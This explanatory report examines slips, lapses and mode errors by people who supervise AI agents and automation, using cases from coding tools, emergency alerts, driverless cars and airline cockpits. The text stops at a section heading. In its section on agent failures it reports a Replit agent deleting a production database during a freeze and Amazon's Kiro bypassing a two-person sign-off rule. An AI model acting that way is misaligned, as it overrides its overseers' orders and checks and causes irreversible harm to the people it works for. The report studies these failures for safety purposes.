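# Slips and mode errors by people who supervise autonomous agents

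## What supervisors of agents do, and the main kinds of human error

A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do, even though their aim was sound. A mode error is a slip in which the person gives a machine an input that suits one state while the machine is in another. Psychologists have collected examples of such errors for decades, in settings from kitchens to cockpits. These errors now also concern anyone who supervises an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, running commands and changing files. Here, a supervisor is a person who sets tasks for an automated agent, watches it, approves or refuses its actions, and can stop it.

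One such supervisor was using an August 2025 build of the code editor Cursor, and described the incident in a Cursor forum post titled *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*. The user was typing a message while Cursor's agent worked. Just as the user pressed Enter to send it, a pop-up appeared asking to check out files, an operation that can replace current files with stored copies. The keypress approved the request, and the user had to recreate lost work. This is one person's report, and the reply on the forum asked for a video. Still, the error seems to involve no bad judgement, because the user meant to send a message and never decided that the agent should check out the files.

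### The work of supervision

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, a term much older than today's AI agents. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as what people do to start, monitor and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides it into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Much of this work is mental, but supervisors control the machine only through small physical acts, such as pressing a key or typing a number, and they can make mistakes in those acts even when their reasoning is sound.

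A control-room operator at a power station or chemical plant sets target values for the automatic controllers, watches displays and alarms, confirms steps that the automation may not take alone, switches controllers between automatic and manual, and can shut the process down. A software developer with a coding agent does much the same. The developer describes a task, watches the output, answers approval prompts (the agent's requests for permission to take one specific action), changes the permission mode (the setting that decides which actions need approval and who or what gives it), and interrupts the agent when it goes wrong.

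*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, 63% required approvals or warnings before risky actions, and 53% restricted what the agent could reach. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong approach (65%), while only 34% named a risky or destructive command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners similar questions, and 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Although 83% of developers in the first survey said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

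The operator and the developer differ in one way that matters for error. The operator's job for the shift is to watch the plant, while the developer commonly supervises the agent while doing other work, with the same keyboard and sometimes in the same window, as the Cursor user did.

### Slip, lapse, mistake and violation

The British psychologist James Reason, in his 1990 book *Human Error*, defined error as any occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The University of New Mexico still teaches this definition to medical staff in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*. Reason classifies errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book. If the person did not intend to act, the event was an involuntary movement, not an error. If the person intended to act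 but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but the outcome still fell short, the fault is probably in the plan, and Reason calls the error a mistake.

A slip happens in the execution. An operator who means to close valve 12 turns the handle of valve 13.

A lapse is a failure of memory in carrying out a sound plan. For example, a developer turns off an agent's permission prompts for one long job, intends to turn them back on afterwards, and forgets. James Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent kind of error, because an intended step can drop out at so many points: during planning, while the person holds the intention in memory, during the action, or at the check that should have caught the omission.

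In a mistake, a person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, a developer reads a deletion command and approves it, believing that the folder holds only temporary files, when it actually holds customer records. Some mistakes come from misapplying a familiar rule, and others from having no rule and needing to work out an answer on the spot.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, as when a developer whose employer requires someone to read every command switches the prompts off to meet a deadline. Reason's diagram of unsafe acts, which De Montfort University's *Types of Error* reproduces, places violations beside mistakes, under intended actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 80 of its 290 reports partly to users who let actions through automatically. Some of those users had accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds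 of prompts per session. If no rule forbade this, their choice was a judgement, good or bad, and not a violation.

The American psychologist Donald Norman, who developed a general classification of error with Reason, draws some of these distinctions differently. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) leaves violations out of the study of error and treats a memory lapse as a kind of slip, or as a kind of mistake if the person forgot the goal or the plan. Reason's separate category for lapses is more useful for supervision because lapses and slips need different remedies. A reminder helps the developer who forgot to restore the prompts but does little for the operator who grasped the wrong handle.

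The size of the harm is a poor guide to the type of error. Reason observes that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while an operator's slip at a control in Chernobyl in 1986 was a necessary but not sufficient cause of the reactor's destruction. Managers, journalists and lawyers tend to look for a blunder as large as its consequences, even though there often isn't one.

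People sometimes make ordinary slips when working with AI agents. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human ran experiments with a team of agents, and the human's errors were mostly slips, misread status or inaccurate estimates. The human once gave the agents the wrong data folder and another time supplied a measurement value that was off by a factor of ten. An agent caught both errors. The study does not separate slips from poor estimates, so it gives no rate for slips alone.

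### How an intention turns into the wrong action

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes the mechanism most relevant to supervisors. From roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, Norman inferred a theory of how people turn intentions into movements. The theory's basic unit is the schema, an organised piece of memory that can direct an action.

Suppose a developer wants to refuse an agent's request and tell the agent to use the test database. This intention activates a parent schema, the highest-level plan for the whole act. The parent schema activates child schemas for moving to the refusal option, typing the correction, and pressing Enter. Each of these can have children of its own, down to the movements of the fingers. An active schema runs only when the situation matches its triggering conditions well enough.

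In Norman's theory, a schema can run without an exact match between its trigger conditions and the situation, which leaves room for error. The more active the schema, the rougher the match can be. A skilled person can therefore form the top-level intention and leave the rest to run largely by itself, except at a few critical choice points. Norman gives the example of driving home from the university. To stop at the fish store, he must deviate from a well-learned route. If the schema for the deviation is not active enough when he reaches the turning, he continues on the usual route and arrives home without fish.

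Norman sorts slips into three classes, according to where this sequence fails.

Norman divides slips of faulty intention into mode errors, in which the person misclassifies the situation, and description errors, in which the person specifies the intended act too loosely. He leaves out bad goals and bad decisions, which he does not count as slips. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, documents a shortcut that could lead to a mode error. Pressing Shift and Tab together normally switches the session to the next permission mode, so a developer can use it to leave plan mode, in which the agent only proposes changes. If a finished plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it, so a developer who hasn't noticed the plan could approve it by mistake. Wrong-target errors, in which the person carries out the intended action on the wrong object,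 are usually description errors. For example, "stop the agent in the dark window" is no longer specific enough once a second dark window is open.

In *faulty activation*, a schema becomes active when it should not, or fades when it should stay active. The important case for supervisors is the capture error, in which a frequent, well-practised action replaces the intended one. An operator who acknowledges the same harmless alarm all night may acknowledge a different one with the same movement. Faulty activation also includes many reflexive approvals and several kinds of forgetting, such as skipping a step, repeating one, or forgetting the intention while continuing the action.

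In *faulty triggering*, the right schema is active but runs at the wrong time or not at all. A supervisor may answer one prompt with the reply meant for the next, or think about telling the agent to stop and later believe that they did. Norman describes a computer user who thought of typing the character that deletes a line, carried on without typing it, and got an error message.

This scheme has no separate category for outdated-state errors, in which an action suited an earlier state of the system but not the present one. They are most like mode errors, because the person has misclassified the situation. They differ in that the controls still do what the person thinks they do, but something else has changed, such as a tank that has filled or a file that has moved.

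The theory also explains why people catch some slips at once and miss others. To notice a slip, a person must compare the act with the intention at the same level of detail. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked for the "window". The driver repeated the request several times without noticing the mistake, because the driver was checking only whether the word came out properly, and it did. A mode error is likely to go unnoticed for the same reason, since the supervisor presses the key they meant to press and nothing about the movement feels wrong.

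Norman refused to give percentages for these categories, because people who write down slips choose which ones to record. He also thought that most slips have several causes, and many of his examples would fit more than one category. The Cursor case also fits more than one. Pressing Enter did one thing before the pop-up appeared and another after it, as in a mode error, but the change came too late for the user to take it in.

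### Why practice helps with mistakes and breeds slips

Skilled people make more slips than novices, according to *The Design of Everyday Things*, because they perform a task automatically while attending to something else, whereas novices have to think about each step. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". He estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are capture errors, in which a strong habit intrudes. These tend to happen during frequent tasks in familiar surroundings, and only when attention is elsewhere and some change has made the habit wrong. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker into a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died.

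Practice helps prevent many mistakes. People are most prone to error when they have no ready rule for a situation, and experience makes such situations rarer. But experts still make mistakes, because they also have more rules to misapply. Reason gives the example of a doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis.

The lecture notes in Calvin University's *Safety* give the chance of an error on any one step of a learned procedure as typically 1–5%, well below the chance for a step of problem-solving. Slips still outnumber mistakes overall, because people spend most of their time on learned procedures. The notes cite no study for the 1–5% range, so it serves only as an illustration. If the chance of a slip is 1% per prompt and errors are independent, a supervisor who answers 100 approval prompts in a day has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of making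 at least one slip.

Supervising an agent can involve "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of projects, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and 33.6% of their respondents said that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in code review. As 400 people repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same repositories.

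These figures show declining attention, the condition in which slips occur, but they do not measure slips themselves. Some of the extra approvals may reflect trust that the agents had earned. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Reflexive clicking probably explains part of the gap, but plans also leave more room for honest disagreement than routine commands do. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for a mode in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It began making that mode the default in August 2026. The mode removes many chances to slip at an approval prompt, but supervisors still have to choose modes, pick out the right agent and stop it.

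Other features of the job besides repetition make errors more likely. *The Design of Everyday Things* warns that people act on the wrong object more often when the objects look alike and when there are more of them, as with a row of identical switches in a control room or a set of agent sessions in identical windows. Mode errors are more likely when the equipment doesn't show its mode, or when hours have passed since the person set it. Interruptions, the immediate cause of most memory lapses, are part of the job because every approval prompt is one.

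These conditions lead to four kinds of error. The kinds overlap, and people could dispute whether every case is a slip, but each kind needs a different remedy.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The input suits the mode that the supervisor believes is active, while another is active | A developer presses Shift and Tab to leave plan mode and approves the waiting plan |
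| Wrong-target error | The supervisor carries out the intended action on the wrong object | With four agent sessions open, a developer stops the one that was working properly |
| Outdated-state error | The action suited an earlier state of the system | An operator reads a tank level, takes a phone call, then opens the inlet valve on a tank that has since filled |
| Reflexive or misdirected approval | A habitual or unrelated keypress grants permission | A developer presses Enter to send a message, and the keypress approves a pop-up that has just appeared |

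## How to tell a slip from a misjudgement

Mode errors are hard to classify as either slips or mistakes. Donald Norman counts them as slips, but a person who makes one presses the key they meant to press. Norman's 1981 paper describes an experimental text editor that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. If a user tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode, the correctly typed keystrokes deleted the entire manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo.

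The argument for calling this a mistake goes like this:

1. A slip is an action that departs from what the person meant to do.
2. The user meant to type the letters of "edit", and typed them.
3. The user typed them because of a false belief, that the editor was in text mode.
4. If an action goes as planned but the plan rests on a false belief, the error is a mistake.
5. Therefore the user made a mistake and not a slip.

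Premise 1 is Norman's definition, and premise 4 follows from James Reason's account of mistakes. Premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 2 is true, but it leaves out that the user also meant to insert a word into the manuscript and that this did not happen.

### Key presses and their effects

A single act has many correct descriptions. Here the user moved their fingers, typed four letters, gave the editor a destructive command and lost a manuscript. Philosophers of action say that an act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The user typed the letters intentionally but gave the command unintentionally.

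Whether the error is a slip therefore depends on whether "what the person meant to do" refers to the key presses or to their effect. The user pressed the keys they meant to press, so the argument above succeeds on the first reading. On the second reading, the error is a slip, because the user meant to insert a word and did something else.

Norman's paper leans towards using the effect to decide whether an action was intended, but does not fully commit to this. It defines a slip as an action that was not intended, yet describes the action in a mode error as "intended and appropriate" for the situation as the person understood it. It adds that the intention, the choice of act and the execution are all in order, and that the fault lies in how the person classified the situation. These statements are consistent if the person intended to insert a word and the unintended action was the command.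 Even so, it is odd that Norman classes mode errors as faults in forming the intention.

Reason classifies an error by whether the actions went as planned, which gives two possible answers here. If the plan was to type four letters, the actions went as planned and the error is a mistake, probably the kind that comes from misapplying a familiar rule ("to add a word, type it"). If the plan was to insert a word, the actions did not go as planned and the error is a slip. Reason's definitions don't treat mode errors separately, so they don't settle how finely to describe the plan.

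Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, decline to class mode errors as either slips or misjudgements. They find it "problematic" to call mode errors slips, because the person not only failed to turn an intention into the right action but had also lost track of the state of the device. They prefer to describe a mode error as a breakdown of the person and the machine together, since it takes both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

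For supervisors, it is more useful to describe an action by its effect, because they press keys on a control panel or in a coding tool to give particular orders. But this description needs a limit, because every mistake also has some unintended effect and would otherwise count as a slip. For example, an operator who follows the wrong procedure and damages a pump did not intend the damage, but the error is still a mistake.

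A reasonable test is to compare the order the machine received, such as "approve this plan" or "delete this folder", with the order the person meant to give. If the two differ, the person slipped. If they match but the order was a bad one given the state of the world, the person misjudged.

### A working test

The following test is this report's own proposal and does not come from Norman or Reason. No study has checked whether different people would apply it the same way.

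An error is a slip if the person, shown the true state of the system at the moment they acted, would have said at once "that is not what I meant", without reconsidering their aim. It is a mistake if they would have said "I meant to do that, but I was wrong".

Saying "I wouldn't have done that if I had known" doesn't show whether an error was a slip or a misjudgement, because almost anyone who acts on a false belief could say it.

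The test works in clear cases. The user of the text editor would say "I was inserting a word". A developer who pressed Shift and Tab to leave plan mode, and so approved a waiting plan, would say "I was changing the mode". Both slipped, as did the person in one of Reason's examples, which Norman repeats, who picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman lists this with the mode errors but concedes that it could be a capture error. The test can't settle which kind of slip it was, because it only separates slips from mistakes.

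Errors are harder to classify when the false belief is about something other than the controls. A developer might approve deleting a folder of customer records, thinking the files are temporary. This is a mistake rather than a slip, because the developer meant to approve deleting that folder and the agent received exactly that order. The developer has to reconsider the judgement that the folder was disposable. The error can still sound like a slip, since the developer, shown the contents, might well exclaim "I didn't mean to delete customer records!"

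If the developer had instead misread the folder's name, they would say "I meant the other folder", and the error would be a slip. The two cases would look identical in the logs, with the same prompt, key press and loss.

The test gives no clear answer for many outdated-state errors. The operator whose tank filled during a phone call meant to open the inlet valve and opened it, which suggests a misjudgement. But the plan was sound when the operator made it, and they never judged that a full tank should take more water. It seems the operator could honestly say either that they meant to do it or that they didn't.

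Comparing the act with the intention also fails when there was hardly any intention. A supervisor who has approved prompts by reflex all day may have meant nothing in particular by the last approval.

### Two false alerts

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent people across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency (2018) announced the same day that the cause was "human error". The governor and agency officials later said an employee had pushed the "wrong button" or picked the wrong option from a drop-down menu, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HI-EMA worker believed state was under attack, FCC says*. On that account, the employee meant to send a test but sent a live alert, which would be a slip.

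Investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, reached a different conclusion. Wiley (2018) presented their preliminary findings in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, 17 days after the alert. The night-shift supervisor had decided to run a surprise drill for the incoming day shift. At 8:05 a.m. the supervisor phoned the day-shift officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included the sentence "this is not a drill", contrary to the agency's script for the drill.

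In a written statement, the officer at the alert terminal reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believing the attack was real. Other officers who heard the recording understood it was an exercise. At 8:07 the officer chose a live alert from a menu of live and test templates and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

If the statement is true, this was a mistake, not a slip. If someone had told the officer at that moment that the call was a drill, the officer could not have said "I meant to send a test". They meant to warn the public and did so because they wrongly believed the threat was real, not because they were wrong about what the software would do. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018) pointed out that the statement contradicted the officials' story about the menu.

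The evidence that the officer believed the threat was real is limited. The officer refused to be interviewed, and Wiley told the commission that its staff could not fully judge the claim. Wiley noted that the officer correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill", but this is weak support, since someone who knew it was a drill could have remembered them too. The FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, was more definite. It found that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real", and it named the failure to hear or understand the exercise instructions as the primary human error. That account is better supported, but it seems to depend heavily on the officer's own statement. The choice of template and the click on "yes" would have been the same whether or not the officer believed the threat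 was real.

The false alert in Ontario two years later is easier to classify. At 7:23 a.m. on 12 January 2020, the province's emergency operations centre warned the public of an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station. Investigators for the Government of Ontario traced the alert to a routine check. At each shift change, a duty officer was supposed to log in to the live alerting system and log out again, then log in to a separate training system and send a practice alert. That morning the officer logged in to the live system, believed they had switched to the training system, selected the ready-made message for Pickering and sent it.

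The officer recognised the error immediately. At 7:25, within two minutes of the alert reaching the public, they told a supervisor that it was meant for the training system. This is very nearly the reply that identifies a slip under the working test. The error was a slip because the officer's aim, to practise sending an alert, was still sound.

The kind of slip is less certain. It was a mode error if "live" and "training" count as two states of the same tool. But the two systems could be open at once, so the officer may have picked the wrong window, which would be a wrong-target error. It could also have been a lapse, if the officer skipped logging out and later believed they had done so.

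The centre's tools made any of these easy. The live and training systems used identical templates, and the training versions carried no "exercise" label. A single user could write and send an alert. The National Observer (2020) quotes the investigators' finding that the two systems' prompts were "nearly identical", except that the live system had one final confirmation prompt, which the officer must have got past. According to the logs, duty officers also did not consistently send practice alerts at shift changes, so some may not have known the normal sequence well enough to notice an extra step.

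The right remedy depends on whether the error was a slip or a mistake. Clear labels on the live system would probably have helped in Ontario. They would have done little in Hawaii if the officer's statement is true, because the officer was looking for the live alert. Wiley criticised Hawaii's software for using the same interface and confirmation question for tests and real alerts. That design was hazardous, and a similar hazard led to the officer's error in Ontario, but by the Hawaii officer's account it did not cause the alert there.

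Other changes would have been more likely to prevent the alert in Hawaii. The night supervisor could have kept to the script. The day supervisor could have been in the right place to oversee the drill, but misunderstood which shift it was for. The agency could also have required a second person to agree before an alert went out, a rule Hawaii adopted afterwards. That would probably have stopped the alert, because colleagues in the same room knew it was an exercise. The rule might well have worked in Ontario too, provided the second person checked which system was open.

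Recognising a slip at once does not guarantee a quick recovery. Hawaii took 38 minutes to send a correction, and Ontario took 108 because supervisors were unsure whether or how to issue a second alert.

### A wrong answer to a driverless car

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a more recent case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone.

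The NTSB's preliminary account gives no reason for the wrong answer. The assistant may have looked at the images and concluded that the signals were off, which would be a misjudgement. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, which may have made that conclusion more tempting if the assistant could see them. Or the assistant may have meant to answer "Yes" and selected the wrong reply. They may also have had another car's question in mind, or relied on an image from before the stop arms came out.

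We can't use the working test to choose between these possibilities, because nobody has published what the assistant believed or intended. To decide, investigators would need the images the assistant saw, a log of any other open requests, and the assistant's own account, preferably from the same morning. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the report in March 2026.

Regulators have mostly treated Waymo's trouble with school buses as a fault in the vehicles. In December 2025 the company told the US road-safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If the software recognised school buses better, cars could send assistants fewer questions. But on 12 January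 the car had already stopped, and it moved off after a person gave it the wrong answer.

### When the agent departs from the order

In other cases the person did nothing wrong at the controls. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data the business ran on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's message that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze" (a freeze is an order to change nothing).

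The founder had ordered a freeze, and nothing suggests that the founder meant to give a different order. The agent deleted the database while the freeze was in force. This was an agent failure, so the question of whether the founder made a slip or a mistake doesn't arise for the deletion itself. The classification doesn't depend on the agent's message, which reads like a confession but is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, since a language model can produce such a sentence whatever the cause.

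It helps to compare what the supervisor meant to order, what the agent was told, and what the agent did. If the order differed from what the supervisor meant, the supervisor slipped. If the agent did something other than what it was told, the agent failed. If the supervisor gave the intended order, the agent followed it, and the result was still bad, the cause was probably the supervisor's misjudgement.

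Some incidents involve more than one of these. Letting an experimental helper near live data was arguably a misjudgement, whoever made the decision, and it came before the agent's failure. Wang and colleagues also describe an incident in which Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. The agent bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The bypass looks like an agent failure, but if an engineer had meant to narrow the agent's access and forgot, there was also a lapse. If nobody had thought about the access at all, the earlier error was in planning.

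Collections of AI incidents are little help in estimating how often supervisors slip. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, by what broke down between the agent and the people around it. They found that the databases record this interaction unevenly. They also included only cases in which the agent caused an actual failure or harm. That made sense for a study of agent failures, but it could easily leave out cases in which a supervisor gave the wrong order and the agent carried it out correctly.

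### The objection to "human error"

Some safety researchers would object to sorting errors into slips and misjudgements. Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" is a judgement people make in hindsight, not a distinct kind of human performance. Citing the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, they write that for scientists and investigators "there is no such thing as human error". Sidney Dekker, who joined them as an author for the second edition of their book, has made similar arguments.

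The objection has experimental support. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe studies in which two groups judged the same conduct, and the group told that it had ended badly judged it more harshly. In one such study, anaesthetists consistently rated care as substandard when the outcome was bad and identical care as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. In other experiments, people who knew how events had turned out overestimated how predictable the outcome had been, even after being warned not to.

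Investigators who reason in this way tend to stop at the last person who could have acted differently. That person is then retrained, supervised more closely or fired, as was the officer who sent Hawaii's missile alert, but the next person still faces whatever made the error likely.

Woods and Cook's best example is from the 1940s, when investigators blamed pilots for a series of military crashes. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied pilots in the cockpit and found that they misread instruments or operated the wrong control relatively often, especially when they were busy. The errors followed from the layout of the displays and controls, and changing the layout changed how the pilots performed.

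This criticism also applies to the working test. The test asks what someone meant at the moment they acted, but people usually answer after they know the result. Woods and Cook report that people misremember even what they knew beforehand. Someone who has just wiped a manuscript has an obvious motive to say "that's not what I meant", and may come to believe it. Early evidence is therefore more reliable than later explanations. The Ontario officer's call within two minutes is good evidence, though it too came after the alert had gone out. The Hawaii officer's statement is weaker, because the officer wrote it knowing that the alert had caused a panic.

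Most of a good reply to the objection comes from the critics' own work. Woods and Cook concede that researchers are bad at predicting when errors will happen and how many there will be, but they think researchers are often good at predicting what kind will happen. Predicting the kind of error requires a classification of errors. Fitts and Jones could improve cockpits partly because they looked at which instruments pilots misread and which controls they confused, and a designer could not have learned either from the label "pilot error".

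*Behind Human Error* treats mode error as a useful category. It recommends removing unnecessary modes, showing the current mode and any change of mode more clearly, and making actions reversible, with time to recover before harm follows. To make these changes, designers need to know what the person was trying to do and how the machine treated their input, which is the same information needed to tell a slip from a mistake. They don't need to decide whether the person was to blame.

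So the objection is strongest when "human error" is the finding that closes an investigation, and weaker when someone classifies an error to decide what to change. A mistake can result from a design fault as easily as a slip can. The officer in Hawaii, for example, formed a false belief because someone had played a recording that included the words "this is not a drill".

The reply doesn't stop managers from turning a technical term into an accusation, and they may hear "slip" as carelessness whatever the analyst meant. Counting slips is a more serious difficulty. Woods and colleagues reject the view that human error is a distinct category that people can count and tabulate, and the borderline cases partly support them. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether the operator with the full tank slipped, and they would then report different rates of slips from the same incidents.

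## Mode errors in cockpits and control rooms

A mode error occurs only when a machine's controls do different things in different modes and the person using it has lost track of the current mode. Donald Norman said that designers can cause more errors if they "change the rules" from one mode to the next.

Researchers first studied mode errors in simple programs such as word processors. These programs changed mode only when the user told them to, and then waited for the next command. They had few modes and could show the current one in a single place on the screen. A user who typed something in the wrong mode usually found out quickly.

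Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this picture no longer fitted highly automated machines. Their main example was the flight management system, which could fly an airliner along a programmed route from take-off to landing. Pilots set targets such as an altitude or a speed, chose modes to achieve them, and monitored the system. They had at least five ways to change altitude alone, and had to check several displays to work out which modes were active.

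### Modes that change without a command

A flight management system changes mode when the pilot presses a button, when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or when the system has to keep the aircraft within safe limits. For example, if a pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a climb so steep that the aircraft loses speed, the system switches to level change mode to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb can then change sharply without the pilot touching anything.

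This is an indirect mode change, one that the supervisor did not directly command. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces such changes to the system's internal logic, the conditions it senses, and its interpretation of the pilot's inputs. An input can cause an indirect change when it has a second effect that the pilot did not ask for.

Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, in 1990. On their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Because it was that close, the selection also put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the automation ignores programmed altitude limits. With the engines idling, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending steeply. The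 crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

A supervisor can make two kinds of mode error. In an error of commission, they give an input that is wrong for the current mode, as the user of Norman's text editor did. In an error of omission, they fail to step in because they haven't noticed that the mode has changed, and the machine may then carry on for hours. Unlike an error of commission, an error of omission may leave no input for an investigator to find.

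Sarter and Woods say that avoiding the second kind takes "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Saying that a crew lost mode awareness describes the failure without explaining it. They acknowledge the same limit in the broader term "situation awareness", which they treat as a label for a variety of mental processes. They attribute the failure to gaps in supervisors' understanding of how the modes work, and to displays that make it hard to see what the automation is doing. Each problem makes the other worse, since a pilot who gets little feedback has little chance of discovering a misunderstanding.

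Woods and Sarter found the risk of mode errors greatest when the automation also acts without the crew having just told it to. Crews then tend to learn of the problem from what the aircraft does rather than from the display, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time left to respond.

### What airline pilots missed

Sarter and Woods began with a questionnaire that asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline what had surprised them in ordinary flying. The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, most often the switch from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of the mode that plans and flies descents, and 54 concerned data that the computer rejected. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts because only 15% of the pilots replied, and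 those with surprises to report may have been more likely to answer.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen of them flew the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor sat in the second seat and played air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures. The researchers had built the flight around problems from their earlier work, and at quiet moments they asked the pilots questions, such as which mode indications they expected to see next.

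Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse on questions about less familiar situations.

| What the pilots had to explain | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 included the step of disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Which two main mode indications appear during the take-off roll | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
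| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| How to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

During take-off, the autothrottle controls the thrust levers until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot aborts at 40 knots by pulling the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, and three of them realised this when asked directly. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

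During the approach, the observer also cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to realise, although they were looking at the display. The main sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared, and people are slow to notice when something is missing.

Most of these results measure pilots' knowledge rather than their actions. Nobody in the study aborted a take-off. A pilot who doesn't know that the levers will move forward again could as easily make a mistake as a slip. The best evidence about actions comes from a simpler failure, in which pilots entered a new target and then forgot to engage a mode that would achieve it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, and two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each.

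The study used only 20 volunteers and one specially designed flight, so we can't estimate from it how often pilots make mode errors in service. It is better evidence that people can fly an aircraft competently for a thousand hours without learning how some of its modes behave. In the debriefing, pilots made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this."

Experienced pilots seem to have learned which modes to avoid. When they had to join a course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 used a simple mode they could set quickly from the main panel. Five of the six trainees chose a more automated mode, which took more steps and kept their eyes down longer.

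Later tests examined more directly whether pilots notice a mode change. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change as usual, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. Rosenkrans also quotes Boeing researchers who found that 30–40% of mode changes go undetected, even though the display marks each one with a green box. Pilots may have expected some of those changes and seen no need to check them, so the Boeing figure isn't an error rate. The 1995 result is harder to explain this way, because the pilots went off their path.

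Pilots' reports from 2007 show that minor events can change an autopilot's mode. The captain of a 737-700 reported that turbulence from another aircraft had knocked the automation out of the mode that turns the plane to a chosen heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course. On a DC-9, a first officer cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb.

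Crews can also fail to notice that a mode has not changed. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) discusses Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was shot down in 1983. Barshi, a NASA researcher, thinks the pilots probably did not realise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode. A missing change is probably harder to notice than an actual one, because no new signal appears. Barshi thinks that, four decades later, people still struggle to supervise automation and to know when to take over.

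### Strasbourg, 1992: one number, two meanings

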